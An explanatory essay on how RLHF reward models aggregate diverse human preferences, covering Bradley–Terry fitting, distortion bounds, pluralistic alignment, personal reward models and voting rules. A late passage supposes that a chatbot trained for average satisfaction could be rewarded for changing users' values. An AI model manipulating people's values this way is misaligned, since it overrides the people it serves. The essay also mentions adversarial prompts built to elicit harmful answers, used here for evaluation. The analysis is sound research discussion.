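Most of these companies use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers to requests. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, without letting it move too far from its original behaviour.

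The scores usually come from the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that someone prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, people pick each half the time. They pick A 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% of the time if it is two points higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

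The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is judging it. If two people choose differently, the model treats the difference as random error around a scale they share. In their survey of this research, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the method therefore treats the people who give feedback as interchangeable. That is reasonable if they are judging whether a recipe leaves out a step, but not if they want different things.

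### When a slight preference outvotes a strong one

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose that 60% of users value the religious answer, A, at 1.0 and the secular answer, B, at 0.9. The other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. But the average values are

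$$\bar{u}_A = 0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6, \qquad \bar{u}_B = 0.9$$

In the Bradley–Terry fit, A's score is higher than B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training can then make the chatbot give A almost every time. In the standard theory, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its original probability times $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $k$ is how hard the developer trains. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, after training it gives A 60% of the time when $k$ is 1, 88% when $k$ is 5 and 98% when $k$ is 10.

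The comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much, so collecting more of them would not help. If the 40% had valued A at 0.89 instead of 0, everyone would have made the same choices, but A's average would be 0.956 and A would be the better answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is choosing. When hidden context varies, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers on offer. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

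The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who give feedback come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the method does rank answers by their true averages if people's views vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The grief example doesn't meet this condition because people agree about B but disagree widely about A.

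Borda counts also depend on which other answers are on offer. Suppose the developer adds a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A still beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats its own paraphrase, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average and takes first place. The result improves here, but only by accident. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a practical problem because chatbots produce near-copies all the time. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble others, but then someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count.

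### Aiming for the highest average

If RLHF's problem is that it doesn't find the answer with the highest average value, the obvious target is a method that does. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat a high average as the minimum users could ask for. They describe RLHF as constructing a "mythical" user whose single scale best explains everyone's choices, then optimizing for that user.

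They assume that people choose somewhat inconsistently, which helps. Each person prefers A to B with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that person's values multiplied by a number $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. In the grief example with $\beta = 10$, members of the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the minority would almost always pick B, so B would win 56% of all comparisons. A wins only if $\beta$ is above about 16.

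So we can learn something, but not everything, about how strongly people feel from their inconsistency. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by an alignment method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 10$, users could get a fifth of the achievable value. RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the chatbot must also stay close to its original behaviour.

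A newer method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches the lower limit of about $\beta/2$. It looks for a way of answering that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other, without giving answers a score. These limits describe worst cases, and nobody knows how close real chatbots come to them. Nash learning also doesn't solve the original 60/40 example. If people always pick the answer they value more, A beats B by majority vote, so Nash learning gives everyone A too.

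Asking people better questions might help more than finding a better formula. Halpern and colleagues describe studies in which two comparisons per person were enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of people in a population, because two choices by the same person show which preferences go together. The time people take to choose can also indicate how much they care. *MixDPO* (2026) looks at strength of preference directly and notes that methods designed for diverse users generally assume everyone's preferences are equally strong.

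Even with perfect data, averaging would be difficult because it requires a common unit. If the religious majority's values were really 10 and 9 on the minority's scale, A's average would be 6.0 and B's 5.76, so A would be the better answer after all. The groups' choices between A and B don't reveal which scale is right. Averages also give people a reason to exaggerate. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine two raters who give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third who thinks it deserves 3. By giving it 0, the third rater lowers the average from 5 to 4.

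An average can also hide who gains and who loses. A policy worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, but many people would think the first is fairer.

### What would each target do in the 60/40 case?

Researchers who want AI systems to reflect a range of values call their goal *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of it. *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. *Steerable pluralism* means adopting the perspective that a user or situation calls for. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a given population would.

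The grief example shows how much depends on the choice of target:

| What the chatbot does | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always gives B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Gives each user the answer they value more | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Giving each user the answer that is right for them works best here, but it is possible only because one user's answer doesn't affect anyone else. Matching the population is worse for both groups, even though it sounds fair, and it is much worse for the minority than always giving B. It makes more sense for a system that simulates an opinion poll than for one that consoles people.

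### A shared core with room for difference

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) made the best-known case that designers should look for principles that people with different moral outlooks regard as fair. He argued that the task is not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found it probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so they would have to impose it.

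He borrowed the idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on a principle for different reasons, from the political philosopher John Rawls. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, another because rights are part of a contract between citizens and the state, and a third because rights reduce suffering. Under this proposal, an AI system would respect protections that nearly everyone accepts, such as protection from violence, and leave other questions to the people it serves.

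The principles with the widest support settle the fewest cases. Gabriel acknowledged that rights against harm rule out some actions but don't determine which goals should come first, and that rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. He also cited a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

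Razeghi (2026) makes the same objection in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, using recent data from AI training. In a substantial share of the cases that people label for training, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Labellers then have to use some further judgement, and people differ in that judgement. The seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that people approve of almost everywhere also leave such cases undecided.

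Overton pluralism is an attempt to leave this judgement to the user. If a user asked whether to report a friend who cheated, a chatbot would set out the case for reporting him and the case for silence. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that "reasonable" may be hard to define. The approach also fails when the system has to act, such as when a program that allocates kidneys must choose who gets one.

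A shared core of values therefore seems most useful for ruling out answers that almost everyone rejects, whichever target the designer uses to choose among the rest.

### Separate models for persons or groups

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it might make sense to build several AI systems when people's values differ a great deal, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up and eat at two.

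A developer doesn't need to train a whole model for each person. In *low-rank reward modelling*, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, the system learns a few reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from everyone's choices and represents each person $n$ by a set of weights:

$$R_n = w_{n1}v_1 + w_{n2}v_2 + \dots + w_{nK}v_K$$

One function might favour religious language and another might favour bluntness. The system then needs only enough choices from a new user to estimate $K$ weights. This fits the picture of a shared psychology with motives of different strengths quite well, since everyone has the same functions and only the weights vary. But the functions summarise patterns in people's choices and needn't correspond to anything in the brain.

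The study by Zhang and colleagues is some of the best evidence that a single default serves many people badly. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests to a chatbot, each with four possible answers. Some answers leaned towards tradition or security, and others towards secular reasoning or self-expression. In every country, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of these leanings. When 21 language models of the time answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of people's scores.

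This is also a problem for personal models, because a system can't learn a preference if none of the answers people choose from express it. When the models wrote four answers to a request in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. Standard training methods could not learn these preferences from such data. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%, and the same methods learned much better. The researchers have released 233,319 comparisons collected with this technique.

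Personal models also have drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that they could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A cruel person's model might serve cruelty unless outside limits constrain it. Many decisions also affect several people at once. Two parents with personal assistants, for example, still have to choose one school for their child, and a government may need one system for all its citizens. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

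### A fair procedure for settling conflicts

People who must live with the same decision may accept it more readily if they accept how it was made. *Social choice theory* studies procedures for turning individual preferences into a collective decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that RLHF already contains such a procedure, though it is hidden and possibly flawed, and they propose making it explicit. For example, a jury could rank several answers, a voting rule chosen in advance could combine the rankings, and the developer could train the reward model on the result.

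Their example of why the rule matters has 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B, and two C-B-A. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.

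A third rule compares the options in pairs. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Because these preferences form a cycle, the rule drops the narrowest majority, the one for A over B, and B wins. The same votes can therefore make any of the three options win, depending on the rule.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule fully avoids this kind of trouble. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions. Designers of voting rules usually give up the condition about pairs.

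The main objection to relying on a procedure is that people can also disagree about the procedure, and if they vote on it, they need a rule for that vote. Gabriel saw this danger of a regress, but thought people could still compare proposals through democratic discussion and give the chosen one legitimacy. That seems to me to describe how constitutions work, though they also protect some rights from majorities, for good reason.

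Gabriel also considered Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which doesn't need a vote. Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Suppose the chatbot in the grief example must give everyone the same answer. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would have a 40% chance of getting nothing from A but would be certain to get 0.9 from B, so they would almost surely choose B. The veil is less helpful when each option is terrible for somebody.

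A good rule can also fail when a program applies it. A real reward model scores all answers with the same limited set of parameters, so improving one score can make another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some such models can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that makes fewer errors of this kind than the usual fitting method, but so far only for simple reward models.

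None of these targets suits every decision. Personal models seem best for requests that affect only the user, and a fair procedure for decisions that bind everyone, with widely shared protections limiting both. The average helps spot cases where a majority's slight preference overrides a minority's strong one, but it is too sensitive to the choice of units to settle those cases alone.

### Does it matter where a difference comes from?

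The 40% of people who dislike answer A in the 60/40 example might have grown up without religion, lost their faith or inherited a temperament that makes religious language grate on them. The comparisons, the averages and the need for a rule would be the same in each case.

Hidden context can come from differences in the instructions raters receive, even without differences between the raters themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which some raters had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both kinds of judgement. A version that estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the low end cut the rate to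 13.4%.

The cause of the disagreement could affect whether it would last if people learned more. An explanation might remove it if the 40% reject A because they have misread it, but probably not if they reject it because of a settled temperament. But a difference with a genetic origin isn't necessarily permanent, and a religious outlook learned in childhood can survive a lifetime of study. Because the origin of a difference is at best a clue to whether it would last, researchers would have to study what changes it.

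Treating every changeable value as a mistake would also be dangerous. If a chatbot could persuade the 40% to value A at 1.0, A's average would rise to 1.0 and overtake B's. Training for high average satisfaction could then reward the chatbot for changing people's values as well as for satisfying them. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers could use "corrections" for bias to remove feedback they find inconvenient. A safer test, also used in CEV, is whether people themselves would endorse the change.

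The cause of a difference might also affect whether data from one population can represent others. If the difference comes from religion or law, a sample from one country could miss it. If it comes from alleles that are about equally common everywhere, one country might contain most of the variation, but only if those alleles have similar effects elsewhere. That is risky to assume, because the genetics of agreeableness were only moderately consistent even among Western countries. It is simpler to ask people in the other countries, and to ask again later, since attitudes can change greatly within a generation.

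Adding more raters doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If only 5% of the raters in the grief example came from the group that dislikes A, the average for A would appear to be 0.95, above B's 0.9, and recruiting ten times as many raters from the same source wouldn't correct the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about pooled labels from contractors, which reflect an implicit rule for combining those contractors' preferences rather than what society prefers.

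### Why ancestry would be a poor guide

A single set of weights for "human values" would be right only if everyone gave loyalty, fairness, security and other goods the same importance, and even neighbours differ too much for that. The grief example would arise within every population even if geneticists proved that all populations have identical averages.

Some of the spread that Zhang and colleagues found must be chance. Each person judged 20 requests, and about 14 of these concerned the two dimensions in question. If those 14 were split equally between them, each score rests on about seven choices, and someone choosing at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. But the twin studies of values suggest that there are real differences as well.

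Proof that populations differ would make the problem only slightly harder. If two ancestry groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations in how much weight they give a value, a designer who assigned every user their group's average would capture only about 1% of the variation in that value.

Asking people about their values works far better than inferring them from ancestry. A short set of questions whose answers correlate at 0.5 with how much someone values loyalty would explain 25% of the variation, or 25 times as much as ancestry. Once a system had those answers, ancestry would probably add less than 1%. The answers would also reflect a user's own upbringing, conversions and changes of mind, whether or not these were typical of people with similar ancestors.

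Designers who want groups can form them from people's choices. Conitzer and colleagues contrast fixing groups in advance, for example by building one system per country, with forming them after people have given feedback. In the grief example, the second method would group a secular Brazilian with a secular Indian, and each might have a devout sister in the other group.
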